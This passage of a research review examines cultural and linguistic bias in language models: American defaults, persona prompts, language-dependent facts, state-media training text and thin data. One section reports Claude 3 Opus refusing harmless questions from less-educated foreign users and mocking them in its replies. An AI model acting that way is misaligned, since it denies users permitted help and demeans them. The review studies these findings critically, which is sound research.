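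Multiplying the shares by three puts the two measures on the same scale, because it gives approximately how often the model chose a culture's option when it was available. The factor is three because a model that picks one option out of four picks the average option 25% of the time, which is three times the equal share of 0.083. DeepSeek's difference is then about 0.37 with no context and 0.18 with the location and instruction. Across the six models, the average difference falls from about 0.33 to 0.17, so on this reading the extra context roughly halves the gap.

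Poorly covered cultures also gain a lot in absolute terms. Without context, the models chose Northern Nigeria's option about 9% of the times it was available, compared with 41% when given the location and instruction. The paper says that the location alone has near zero effect in places for Northern Nigeria and Ethiopia, but the rises in its figures are 25 to 41 points, or about six points less if the default is on the same scale.

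The problem remains even when users give all the context that could reasonably be expected of them. A user who says they are in Northern Nigeria and want a local answer gets one 41% of the time, compared with an average of 60% across all 12 cultures.

Some of these failures may come from the test. Many Americans eat toast for breakfast, but the test marks a model wrong for picking toast for an American user because it assigns that option to the United Kingdom. "Porridge" is also a vague description of the savoury rice dish people eat in West Java. Such overlaps limit how high models can score, but it's hard to say by how much.

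Equal shares are also a debatable ideal. Arora and colleagues treat any departure from 0.083 as bias, which gives Assam, a single Indian state, the same weight as China. They also count West Java, an Indonesian province, separately from Indonesia. All the questions are in English, which is some reason to favour British and American customs if a model is meant to be useful to as many users as possible. An even split would be fairer in one sense, but it would give most users answers that don't fit their own customs.

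The added facts in the fourth condition barely changed the models' choices. The paper takes this as evidence that the default is too deeply embedded for facts in a prompt to shift it. But the prompt didn't say where the user was, and a list of what people eat in four places gives no reason to prefer one place's food. A better test would combine the facts with a location, especially for Northern Nigeria, where the models may not know which option is local.

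Better models might do better, as the six include small ones such as Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-5.4 Nano. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B followed the location most often, although they also had the strongest defaults. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on everyday norms in 90 named societies. The correlation between GPT-5.4's estimates and people's actual answers averaged 0.86 for Western societies, 0.82 for Asian ones and 0.76 for African ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same results. So the ranking of regions persists in much stronger models, though GPT-5.4's estimates still matched African answers fairly closely, and its average error was about the same for Africa as for the West.

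### Asking the model to be from somewhere

Cultural prompting, as some researchers practise it, goes further than giving the user's location. It tells the model to answer as a member of the culture. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models instructions such as "You are an average person from France answering a survey question." The survey came from the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who scored national cultures on six dimensions, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Each model answered its 24 questions 50 times for each of six countries, and 50 times with no country. The researchers then added up the differences between the model's six scores and the country's:

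distance = Σ |model's score − country's score|

A distance of 0 would be a perfect match. When the prompt named the country, the total distance from the six countries fell for seven of the eight models. Over all models and countries, it fell by a modest 10%. DeepSeek-V3.1 was among the most responsive models. Its distance fell from 1,037 to 792, or 24%. (The paper gives 31% because it divides by 792 instead of 1,037.) Llama 3.1 got 38% worse, partly because it had started out closer to these countries than any other model.

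The results also varied by country. The match improved by 22% for India and 19% for Japan, but worsened by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. When playing an average French person, all eight models gave answers closer to American scores than to French ones. For example, the distance from DeepSeek-V3.1's answers was 209 to the French scores and 60 to the American scores.

The models' answers about the French may look American partly because of the Hofstede country scores used for comparison. Many of those scores go back to surveys of IBM employees around 1970. The prompt also asks for an impression of a typical citizen, which may invite exaggeration. GPT-5's scores varied especially widely between countries, and Luther and Brown suspect that it adjusted its answers too much.

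In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), models given national personas reproduced people's values more accurately for countries that were richer, better governed and more individualist. A model's country of origin may also matter. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that a model was easier to steer towards people from its developer's country than towards others on a questionnaire about morality. However, DeepSeek's two models were a poor match for China in Luther and Brown's test.

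A persona is also unhelpful for many questions. Someone in Lyon who asks about tax deadlines needs the deadlines under French law, and imitating French attitudes to authority doesn't help the model provide them.

### Does stating a country make answers less accurate?

The experiments so far concern questions whose answers depend on the place. A separate worry is that a user who mentions being from Iran could get a worse answer to a chemistry question, where the country should make no difference.

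The early evidence comes from *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), which tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B by putting short biographies of invented users before multiple-choice questions. The questions included 1,000 on science and 817 on common misconceptions. The table shows the share of science questions that two of the models got right in an experiment that varied the invented users' education and country.

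| User described in the prompt | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| American, highly educated | 94.1% | 95.4% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% |

Claude 3 Opus did much worse for the less educated Iranian, but slightly better for the educated Iranian than for the educated American. GPT-4's results hardly changed. In another experiment, with biographies based on those of real PhD students, Claude lost a few points for educated Iranians, but its scores for educated Chinese users were about the same as with no biography, or better. The evidence mostly concerns one model, and the largest losses were for foreign users with little education, so the paper's summary, that models underperform for people from outside the United States, is too broad.

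Refusals explain some of the loss. Claude declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.0% from less educated Americans and 3.6% when no biography was given. When a Russian villager asked which type of bomb releases most of its energy as heat, Claude said it wasn't comfortable discussing bombs. With no biography, it correctly answered "nuclear". Other replies were insulting, such as one that explained bar charts in mock-Russian English.

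Later work suggests that much of this was a more general weakness of models at the time, whose answers got worse when users included irrelevant personal details. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) put randomly chosen self-descriptions before factual questions. Claude 3 Sonnet, from the same generation as Claude 3 Opus, fell from 88% to 60% on a set of trivia questions. In one reply printed in the paper, a model told a professional swimmer from Colombia that a question about the inventor of the hovercraft didn't seem related to their background. But in another, a model failed to tell an orthodontist which river flows through the Iron Gate gorge, so the mention of Colombia probably didn't cause the first failure.

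Newer models' scores changed much less on the same trivia questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 92.8% to 92.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 didn't change. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet still fell from 53% to 44% on questions about biomedical research. Akpinar and colleagues didn't test the effect of country separately, so their results make a nationality penalty less likely but don't rule it out.

How a chatbot learns about a user's identity may also matter. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared explicit statements, names and earlier conversations, and found that these cues affected answers differently, though all of them lowered accuracy on a set of moral judgements, by up to seven points. A test that uses a one-line biography may therefore poorly predict how a chatbot will answer when it picks up someone's background from their past chats.

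Refusals don't follow a consistent pattern by nationality in the later studies. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete Wikipedia sentences on sensitive subjects. Gemma 3 12B failed to comply 1.8 points less often when users described themselves as Singaporean than when they described themselves as White. Qwen3-VL 8B never refused. The answers to Singaporean users were less similar to the original Wikipedia text, by about 0.01 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Because the study compared a nationality with a race, it is hard to say what caused these differences.

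Studies have found larger differences when the nationality belonged to someone other than the user. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) assigned nationalities to the models themselves. Llama 3.2 refused most often when assigned countries in the Asia-Pacific region, while GPT-4o mini never refused. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) varied the names of people in logic problems. One small model, DeepSeek-R1 7B, refused 46% of the problems with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names. For 23 of the 29 models, however, accuracy with names of any nationality stayed within 4.7 points of accuracy with the letters X and Y.

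Several of the foreign characters in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' 2024 study wrote in broken English, so part of the apparent penalty for being foreign may have been a penalty for their English. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) isolated the effect of language by rewriting real requests for writing help at different levels of fluency. Across 34 open models, the least fluent versions got noticeably worse responses than the most fluent ones. The models echoed the prompts' vocabulary and organisation, but not their spelling mistakes. Imperfect English is harder for users to hide than their nationality, which they can leave out of a question.

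## How the language of a question changes the facts in the answer

A user whose English is shaky can write in another language, but models usually handle other languages less well than English, so they may misread the question or reason about it badly. However, a question in Telugu may bring up information that the model learned from Telugu text and doesn't easily recall in English. An ordinary test score combines these opposing effects.

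Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate them. They gave 79 models multiple-choice questions in 13 languages, from Chinese and French to Nepali and Telugu. The general questions, which need no local knowledge, came from Global-MMLU, a translated version of a widely used English test. The cultural questions came from regional tests built on sources such as local exams. Native speakers kept only those that required local knowledge, such as history, laws, festivals or literature. The models answered both kinds in the local language and in English.

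### Three gaps

The researchers define three gaps for each model and language:

GlobalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on general questions

LocalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on cultural questions

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

Telugu culture should not make an algebra question easier to answer in Telugu, so GlobalGap measures how well a model handles the language. LocalGap includes the same language handicap, plus any advantage from knowledge tied to the language. The difference between the two gaps should isolate that advantage.

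Subtracting percentages would be misleading because the two sets of questions aren't equally hard. A fall from 90% to 80% doubles a model's errors, while a fall from 55% to 45% raises them by less than a quarter. Zhang and colleagues therefore use an item-response model, a statistical method that exam designers use to compare people who have taken different tests. It gives every question a difficulty, b, and every model an ability, θ, on the same scale:

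P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if the model's ability is one point higher than the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two points higher. A computer estimates every ability and difficulty together from the record of right and wrong answers. Questions that most models miss get a high difficulty, and models that answer hard questions correctly get a high ability.

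Each model has a separate ability for each kind of question in each language, but a question has the same difficulty in every language. Difficulty therefore cancels out when the researchers compare a model's results on the same questions in two languages.

The table shows the average gaps, with the languages grouped by how much digital text and other data they have, from least to most. Some rows are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

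| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

For Telugu and Nepali, the difference is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. If a model has a 75% chance of answering a general question correctly in English, a GlobalGap of −1.22 lowers that chance to 47% in Telugu or Nepali. For a cultural question with the same chance in English, the LocalGap of −0.27 would lower it only to 70%. The models still did better in English on cultural questions, but by much less than their general weakness in these languages would predict.

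KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. This is the "masked advantage" of the title. The local language helps a model reach local knowledge, but the model's poor command of the language hides the benefit. For someone in Kathmandu choosing which language to type in, LocalGap is the relevant number, and for Nepali it favours English on average.

The choice of language may be different with a stronger model. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a positive LocalGap in most of the languages, meaning they did better on cultural questions in the local language. They also had some of the smallest handicaps on general questions. The five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic also had a positive LocalGap in their language.

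### How much depends on the translations

Zhang and colleagues assume that translating a question doesn't change its difficulty, which they call translation equivalence. Their method depends heavily on this assumption because the general questions were translated from English into the local language, and the cultural ones from the local language into English.

Suppose translation makes any question 0.3 points harder on the ability scale, enough to lower a 75% chance of a correct answer to 69%. The general questions would then be 0.3 points harder in Telugu, and the cultural ones would be harder in English by the same amount. Both errors raise KnowledgeGap, so a model with no special knowledge in Telugu would appear to have an advantage of 0.6.

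Claude Sonnet 4 translated the cultural questions into English, native speakers rated every translation, and only those rated "good" stayed in the test. That should have removed serious mistakes, but a faithful translation can still be harder to answer than the original, for example if a festival has one familiar name in Telugu and several rare spellings in English. It is debatable whether this is a flaw, since recognising a name more easily in Telugu is one way knowledge can be tied to a language.

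Memorisation could have a similar effect. Models may have seen some of the questions online during training, most likely in the original language. This would help them with general questions in English and cultural questions in the local language, which would again raise KnowledgeGap.

The advantage is probably real, though 0.95 may well overstate it for Telugu and Nepali. On the Chinese questions, models made in China had an average KnowledgeGap of 1.44, compared with 0.74 for the others. All the models were given the same translations, so a translation penalty should have affected them about equally. Chinese developers' models may have been trained on more of the exam questions, but they have presumably also learned more about China from Chinese text. The positive LocalGaps of the strongest models also support the advantage, because they involve no subtraction and depend only on the English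 versions of the cultural questions being fair.

### When the question doesn't name the country

Veselovsky and colleagues found that models localise much better when told the country in English than when left to infer it from the language. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result, which suggests that the local language brings up local knowledge, because their cultural questions all named the country in both languages. Each began with a phrase such as "In Nepal", so the models never had to work out which place the user meant.

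Their test therefore left out the model's default, which plays a large part in the explicit-implicit gap. Asking a question in Nepali can make facts about Nepal easier for the model to recall, but the model can still answer as if the user lived in the United States.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) includes a supplementary test of how models answer questions about vaccination schedules when no country is named. The researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus at how many months old children should receive particular doses, writing the questions in the main languages of 59 countries. They told the models to reply with a single number, which prevented them from listing several countries' rules.

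The models gave the American age in 51 to 69% of cases where a country's official age was different. They were more likely to give the local age when most of the language's speakers lived in one country. GPT-4o gave the right local age in an estimated 8% of cases when 60% of the language's speakers lived in the country, and 17% when 98% did. So the language of the question did sometimes change a medical fact in the answer to the local one, but the models gave the American age much more often.

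The wording of the questions may have contributed, because they used vaccine names such as "DTaP", an abbreviation common in American schedules. The models are also older. But a parent who asks such a question has little reason to suspect that the number comes from another country's health service.

### Buddhism in twelve languages

Knowledge can depend on language because people who write in different languages write about different things. For *A "Perspectival" Mirror of the Elephant*, Luo, Puett and Smith looked up Buddhism and related terms in 12 Asian and European languages, using Google, YouTube, Wikipedia and two early versions of ChatGPT.

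In every language, Google's top 50 results covered the history and basic beliefs of Buddhism, but otherwise they differed a great deal. English searches returned retreat centres and educational sites. Chinese searches returned government websites with the Communist Party's rules for monasteries, and Vietnamese ones returned descriptions of the rituals and daily lives of Buddhists in Vietnam. One Thai result was a Facebook page on the difference between Buddhism and "ghost religion". Wikipedia's French article had a long section on whether Buddhism is a religion or a philosophy, while its Chinese article covered clothing and hairstyles.

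In February 2023, ChatGPT's answers to "Who is Amitabha Buddha?" were almost identical in all the languages tested and resembled Google's top results in English. They left out the features that stood out on Chinese and Vietnamese websites, although Amitabha is a major figure in Chinese Buddhism. The version built into Microsoft's Bing search engine drew on web pages in the language of the question, so its answers varied. It called Buddhism "a religion and philosophy" in English and "an atheist religion" in Thai.

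Web search can affect a chatbot's answer as much as training does. A model that relies on its training may give the English account in every language, while one that searches the web repeats what local pages emphasise. Many chatbots now do both, so users may not know which kind of answer they are getting.

Luo and colleagues relied on scholarly judgment to choose and interpret their examples and did not try to measure the differences between languages, so their study can't show how large or common those differences are. They also call a platform biased if the language of a query keeps it from representing the range of views found worldwide, a very high standard that a two-paragraph answer could hardly meet, and they criticise both the uniform answers and the varied ones. Still, the variation wasn't random, and technical terms such as "Jacobian matrix" gave much the same results in every language.

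### Deaths in airstrikes

In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, how many people had died in particular airstrikes. They randomly chose 50 Israeli strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish strikes on Kurds from a database of conflict events. Each question gave the attacker, date and place. They asked each question 50 times in each side's language: Hebrew and Arabic for the Israeli strikes, Turkish and Kurdish for the Turkish ones.

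ChatGPT's estimates of death tolls were 34% lower on average in Hebrew than in Arabic (±11 points), and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish (±12 points). An earlier version of the paper, *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT* (Kazenwadel and Steinert, 2023), put the gap at 27%, so its exact size is uncertain. In both cases, the estimates were higher in the victims' language. The amount of text in each language doesn't explain this, since Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew but Kurdish has far fewer than Turkish.

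GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny that a strike had happened, or to describe a different event, when asked in the attacker's language. When asked in Turkish about strikes on Kurds, it often described how the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, had killed 13 Turkish captives in a cave. Counting all such answers as zero deaths raises the average gap in reported deaths above 50%.

GPT-3.5's higher death tolls in Arabic don't seem to come from exaggerated Arabic news. The researchers found that Arabic news reports from the days after the Israeli strikes gave death tolls close to those in the database, which relies largely on international media. GPT-3.5's numbers were well above both, even in Hebrew, so the lower Hebrew figures were more accurate but still too high.

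Steinert and Kazenwadel think the model failed to match each strike with its own death toll and instead gave running totals or numbers from deadlier, more famous attacks, which Arabic text presumably discusses more. In Turkish news, the researchers found a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. A model can't learn a number that hardly anyone published in that language, which may explain the denials.

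A small repeat with GPT-4, on ten strikes from each conflict, showed the same pattern. These results are now mainly of historical interest, however, because a current chatbot that searches the web could find a report of the actual strike. It might still find different reports in different languages, or none in Turkish.

### Text written by governments

Sometimes a government writes much of the text available in a language on a subject. Waight and colleagues looked for state material in about 190 million Chinese documents from CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They compared these documents with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles.

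About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, which is 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread elsewhere and would remain even if a developer removed every official website.

Companies don't publish what they train their models on, so the researchers looked for traces of the same text in commercial models. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state material. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

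To test whether text from state-controlled media can change a model's answers, researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese. Different copies received scripted news, other news from state-controlled media, or ordinary Chinese web pages. All three made answers to questions in Chinese more favourable to China's government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. Training on 64,000 scripted articles changed the model's description of China from an autocracy to a democracy.

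The experiment shows that the mechanism is possible, but commercial models probably respond less strongly. The test model's training data had little other Chinese text to balance the articles, and the articles were added late in training, when new material tends to have more influence. The researchers say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

The study also tested commercial models. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one originally in Chinese and one in English, translated so that the readers couldn't tell which was which. For questions about China's politics, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75% of the time. For other questions, the figure was 53%, close to chance. In a separate test, Claude Opus judged pairs of answers from two Claude models. It judged the Chinese answer more favourable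 in 88% of the pairs from Claude Opus itself and 69% of those from Claude Sonnet, the smaller model.

The comparison shows that the language of a question changes which account a user gets, but it doesn't show which account is right. A more favourable answer isn't necessarily less accurate, and English text about China has its own slant. The comparison also can't separate the effect of state media from the effects of other differences between Chinese and English text, such as the ordinary opinions of people who write in Chinese.

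Evidence from other countries makes the state media explanation more plausible. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that each have at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more its language tended to produce answers favourable to its government, compared with English. The pattern didn't appear on questions about the United States or China, so it wasn't just that some languages produce more positive answers about everything. The researchers got similar results with newer models when the paper came out. The relationship is a correlation, but together with the training experiment it is fairly persuasive.

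### Civic questions in 15 countries

Experts in the countries concerned can judge whether an answer is accurate, which favourability scores don't measure. For *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (2026), Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues tested the free versions of eight chatbots in 2025 on 30 topics, two for each of 15 countries, including caste in India, drug use in Romania and elections in Egypt. One group of experts wrote a short reference text on each topic. A second group asked the chatbots neutral questions in English and the local languages, then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

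The answers were mostly good. Factuality averaged 4.38 for Brazil and Egypt and 4.25 for Canada and Japan, while Mexico, Romania and Colombia scored between 3.75 and 3.81. Balance was weaker, with Peru lowest at 3.38 and France and India at 3.50. Across all four measures, Grok had the highest average, at 4.59, and Meta AI the lowest, at 3.63. The choice of chatbot made more difference than the country, since overall country scores differed by only about half a point.

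Dragomir and colleagues conclude that chatbots serve a country better when there is plenty of accessible text about it, especially in English. Egypt fits this explanation. Its press is far from free, yet several chatbots gave detailed accounts of how the authorities persecute gay and transgender people there. International human rights groups have documented this persecution for decades, and a large body of text from outside a country can make up for what people inside it can't publish.

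But the researchers didn't measure how much text was available, and the country scores are hard to compare. Each country had its own topics and probably its own judges, so a half-point difference between countries could come from stricter judges or harder topics. The scores also don't show a clear split between rich and poor countries, as Brazil and Egypt scored higher on factuality than most of the others.

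The study can't show whether people got better facts in English or in their own language, because it reports scores by country, topic and chatbot but not by language. Some of the chatbots' omissions would make a good test of this. The chatbots described the structure of Romania's health system well but largely left out the hospital fires, the infection scandals and the patients who had to bring their own supplies. Romanian news has covered these at length. If chatbots draw more on Romanian writing when asked in Romanian, their Romanian answers should mention the fires more often than their English ones.

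## Why thin training data skews descriptions of a culture

Romanian newspapers have written about the hospital fires, so a model has something to learn from. But many local customs appear in very little text in any language, and visitors may have written much of what exists. Thin coverage leaves gaps in what a model can say about a culture, and it can also skew the answers towards cultures that people write about more.

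### Borrowing from better-covered cultures

During pretraining, each passage changes a model's internal numbers only slightly. If a custom comes up thousands of times, the model forms a strong association between the custom and the place. If it comes up only a few times, the association is weak, and training on other text can weaken it further. When a user asks about the place, the model still produces an answer, and stronger associations from elsewhere influence that answer more.

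A weighted average illustrates the effect. Suppose that people in one region serve a certain dish at 80% of weddings, while the rate for weddings in general is 5%. Suppose also that a model's estimate for the region combines the local mentions with the general rate, which counts for as much as 200 mentions:

estimate = (n × 80% + 200 × 5%) ÷ (n + 200)

Here n is the number of local mentions. With 20 of them the estimate is about 12%, and with 2,000 it is about 73%.

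These numbers are invented, and a language model doesn't work through such a formula. But statisticians deliberately use similar averages, because a small sample is unreliable and the general rate is often a decent guess. The method works well for a region that resembles the average, but when a region differs from it, the estimate tends to fall too close to the general rate, so thin data can produce bias as well as random error. The general rate comes from the training text, so it reflects mostly well-covered cultures rather than the world average.

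### Outsiders' accounts

The little text that exists about a poorly covered culture may also be unrepresentative. As Grice observed, people leave out what everyone around them already knows. A family in Chennai has no reason to explain that it drinks tea, while a travel writer may well mention the filter coffee. Outsiders' accounts can therefore make up a large share of the text, and they tend to focus on what visitors find striking.

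For *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people at an Indian academic institution stories that GPT-4 had written about their home regions, and heard complaints that fit this explanation. "I would say the writer is not from India," one participant said. One story described filter coffee as a staple of every South Indian household, but a participant said that many people there prefer tea. Others objected to stories in which pupils in Rajasthan wore festival clothes to school and a school in Kerala had its own group for Kathakali, a highly specialised form of dance.

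The researchers didn't trace these details to any training text, so they can't show that outsiders were the source. Indian novelists and tourist boards also use clichés, so the details could have come from them.

### How a small lead becomes a near-certainty

The last step happens when software picks the words. Developers can set a number called the temperature, T, which controls how strongly the software favours likely answers:

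new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.1, a model choosing between two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% gives the more likely one about 98% of the time. The wedding dish with a 73% chance would almost always appear, and the one with a 12% chance almost never would.

In the wedding example, the estimate reaches 50% at 300 local mentions. If the software always picked the likelier answer, a modest difference in coverage would determine whether it included the dish. It would always leave the dish out for a region with 250 mentions and always include it for one with 350.

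### Tracing answers to the training text

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) reports an early direct test of where such answers come from. The researchers used OLMo-7B, an open model, because outsiders can search its training data, Dolma. They had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Yemeni. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". For each of 110 cultures, it generated 300 answers about food and 300 about clothing. The researchers then searched Dolma for the foods and garments named in the answers.

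A document counted as linking an item to a culture if it mentioned both and named that culture at least as often as all other cultures combined. If it named the culture less often than that, but at least half as often as the others, the item had to appear within two sentences of the culture's name. For each pair, the researchers calculated

contribution score = documents linking the item to the culture ÷ all documents mentioning the item

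They compared this score across all the cultures for which the model had produced the item. If a culture's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, they classed the item as memorised for that culture. They used a simpler rule for items that came up for five cultures or fewer. The table gives each class's average share of the answers.

| Class | Meaning | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
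| Memorised | Dolma links the item to this culture in particular, as with miso soup and Japan | 4% | 1% |
| Borrowed | The model memorised the item for another culture, as with a kimono on a South Korean | 11% | 4% |
| Diffuse | The item came up for at least half the cultures and belongs to none, as with rice or jeans | 79% | 91% |
| Generalised | The item is a vaguer or combined version of others, such as "robe" for a kimono | 5% | 3% |

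The more documents mentioned a culture, the more items the model had memorised for it, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The model had memorised clothing for only 45 of the 110 cultures. Items from well-covered cultures also turned up more often in answers about other cultures, with a correlation of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing.

Whether poorly covered cultures borrow more is less clear. The correlation between coverage and borrowing was −0.52 for food, as the theory predicts, but only −0.10 for clothing. Li and colleagues attribute the weak correlation for clothing partly to countries such as Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which have reasonable coverage but whose answers contained many items memorised for Iran.

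Yemen fits the theory well. The model had memorised no Yemeni clothing, and about 21% of its answers were borrowed. The United States fits badly, because it is among the cultures that appear most often in Dolma, yet nearly 96% of the answers about American clothing were diffuse and only 3% were memorised.

Li and colleagues attribute diffuse answers to the frequency of certain words. Almost all the diffuse garments appeared in Dolma at least 1,000 times as often as memorised ones. But the American result may be due as much to the study's definitions. Jeans are typically American, but the model gave them to so many cultures that the method assigned them to none. A diffuse answer about Yemen could therefore reflect an unlabelled American default. It could also be accurate, since many people in most countries wear shirts.

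Borrowed items aren't always wrong either. The method credits the hijab to Iran and biryani to India, so it counts a Saudi woman in a hijab and a Pakistani eating biryani as cases of borrowing. Some of the borrowed items in Yemen's 21% may be just as accurate.

The study covers one small model, although a partial repeat with a newer version of OLMo gave similar correlations. The researchers didn't change the training data to see whether the answers changed with it. They established that coverage and memorised items are correlated, and that most of this model's answers about any culture were generic.

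### Names that are also ordinary words

Tests of Arab and Asian names, foods and places show that models don't always do best with the ones that appear most often in their training data. This suggests that thin coverage is only part of the problem.

*Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023) tested models on Arabic sentences with a gap that only an Arab item could sensibly fill. Some models suggested alcoholic drinks after a mention of Islamic prayer. The test's bias score is the share of comparisons in which a model gave a Western item a higher probability than an Arab one. *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) reports that the 16 models scored between about 40% and 65%. A perfect score is 0%, but a model with no preference would score 50%. These results therefore look more like a failure to use the context than a strong preference for the West.

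*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to nine Asian languages, using sentences such as "When I go to Korea, I absolutely have to try ____." Four newer open models assigned a higher probability to the Western item in 30 to 40% of cases. That is better than the 50% expected by chance, but still poor given how clearly the sentences indicate the culture.

Training text probably contributes to skewed descriptions of a culture. Rathore notes that Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western-leaning of the Arabic collections the 2023 researchers examined. A large amount of text in a language can still contain little about its speakers' own culture.

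Naous and Xu (2025) studied the effect of frequency in training data in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*. They asked models to pick out the name of a place, dish or person from a passage, in Arabic and in English translation. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B found 81% of Arab places and 96% of Western ones. In English, it found about 99% of the Arab places and nearly all the Western ones.

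The researchers then counted how often each Arab name appeared in a large web collection. Accuracy was poor for some kinds of names with fewer than ten mentions, which fits the thin-data theory. But it also dropped for names with more than a million mentions, many of which are ordinary Arabic words. The name of the dish makloube also means "flipped", so a model may not recognise it as a food in Arabic text, whereas "lasagna" has no second meaning in Arabic. On common Arab place names with several meanings, models of around 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% accuracy, compared with nearly 90% for most models on names with only one meaning.

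Other languages that use Arabic script add to the confusion. For example, the name of the Moroccan town Ouezzane looks like the Persian word for "weight". Models also did worst with names they process as a single token, because the token is the same whether or not the word is used as a name.

Finding a dish in a passage is a reading task that takes less cultural knowledge than describing a wedding. Still, the results show that a model can appear to favour Western culture for reasons that have little to do with how much text it was trained on, and adding more Arabic text wouldn't necessarily fix those problems.

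### Five biases in ChatGPT's rankings

Kerche, Zook and Graham, in *The silicon gaze*, published in January 2026, named five biases that they saw in ChatGPT's judgments of places. They asked GPT-4o-mini questions such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" and told it to pick one. They ran 20.3 million queries, using 311 comparisons and covering 197 countries plus selected states, cities and neighbourhoods. They presented each pair in both orders. A place gained a point if it won both times and lost one if it lost both times.

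| Bias | Meaning | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Text that is easy to collect, often in English, dominates | France ranks first for bread, while countries in sub-Saharan Africa rank low despite local breads such as kisra |
| Pattern | The model repeats whichever words most often appear together | Rich countries rank high for "smarter" people, and Chad ranks last |
| Averaging | The model condenses varied sources into one widely accepted story | Iran ranks first for poetry, probably because of the fame of Rumi and Hafez |
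| Trope | The model repeats stereotypes too mild for safety filters to catch | North Korea ranks as the stingiest country |
| Proxy | Something countable stands in for a quality that is hard to measure | The United States and Israel rank high for "entrepreneurial spirit", probably because of their start-ups and venture capital |

The category names are useful, but the explanations are educated guesses. Kerche and colleagues call their discussion interpretive, and they didn't examine the training data or compare the rankings with other statistics. Several examples would fit a different category. "France" and "bread" presumably appear together very often, which would make the bread ranking a case of pattern bias. Iran's first place for poetry may not be a distortion, since many people who know the subject would agree with it. But it shows that a country with little coverage in English can rank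 first if much of that coverage repeats one flattering theme.

The rankings also exaggerate the model's confidence. The researchers set the temperature to 0.1 and did not allow answers like "it depends", so a country the model favoured only slightly could win the point nearly every time. When they asked ChatGPT's ordinary web version for the best country in the world, it discussed several criteria and listed several countries, although all of them were rich and most were Western.

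### Three Indian storytelling traditions

Thin coverage could also lead to homogenisation, describing a varied group as if its members were alike. Rathore looked for this in three Indian traditions: the Rajasthani epic of Pabuji, a hero who protects cattle; classical Tamil Sangam poetry; and Bengali folk tales. Claude Sonnet and Gemini each wrote 27 short pieces. A third of the prompts only named the tradition, a third added details, and a third were in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali.

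Rathore compared the pieces with 42 authentic passages, using the same kind of similarity score as Veselovsky and colleagues, where 1 means identical. For both models and all three traditions, the pieces were closer to their own tradition (0.55 to 0.66) than to the other two (0.41 to 0.56), so the models could distinguish the traditions.

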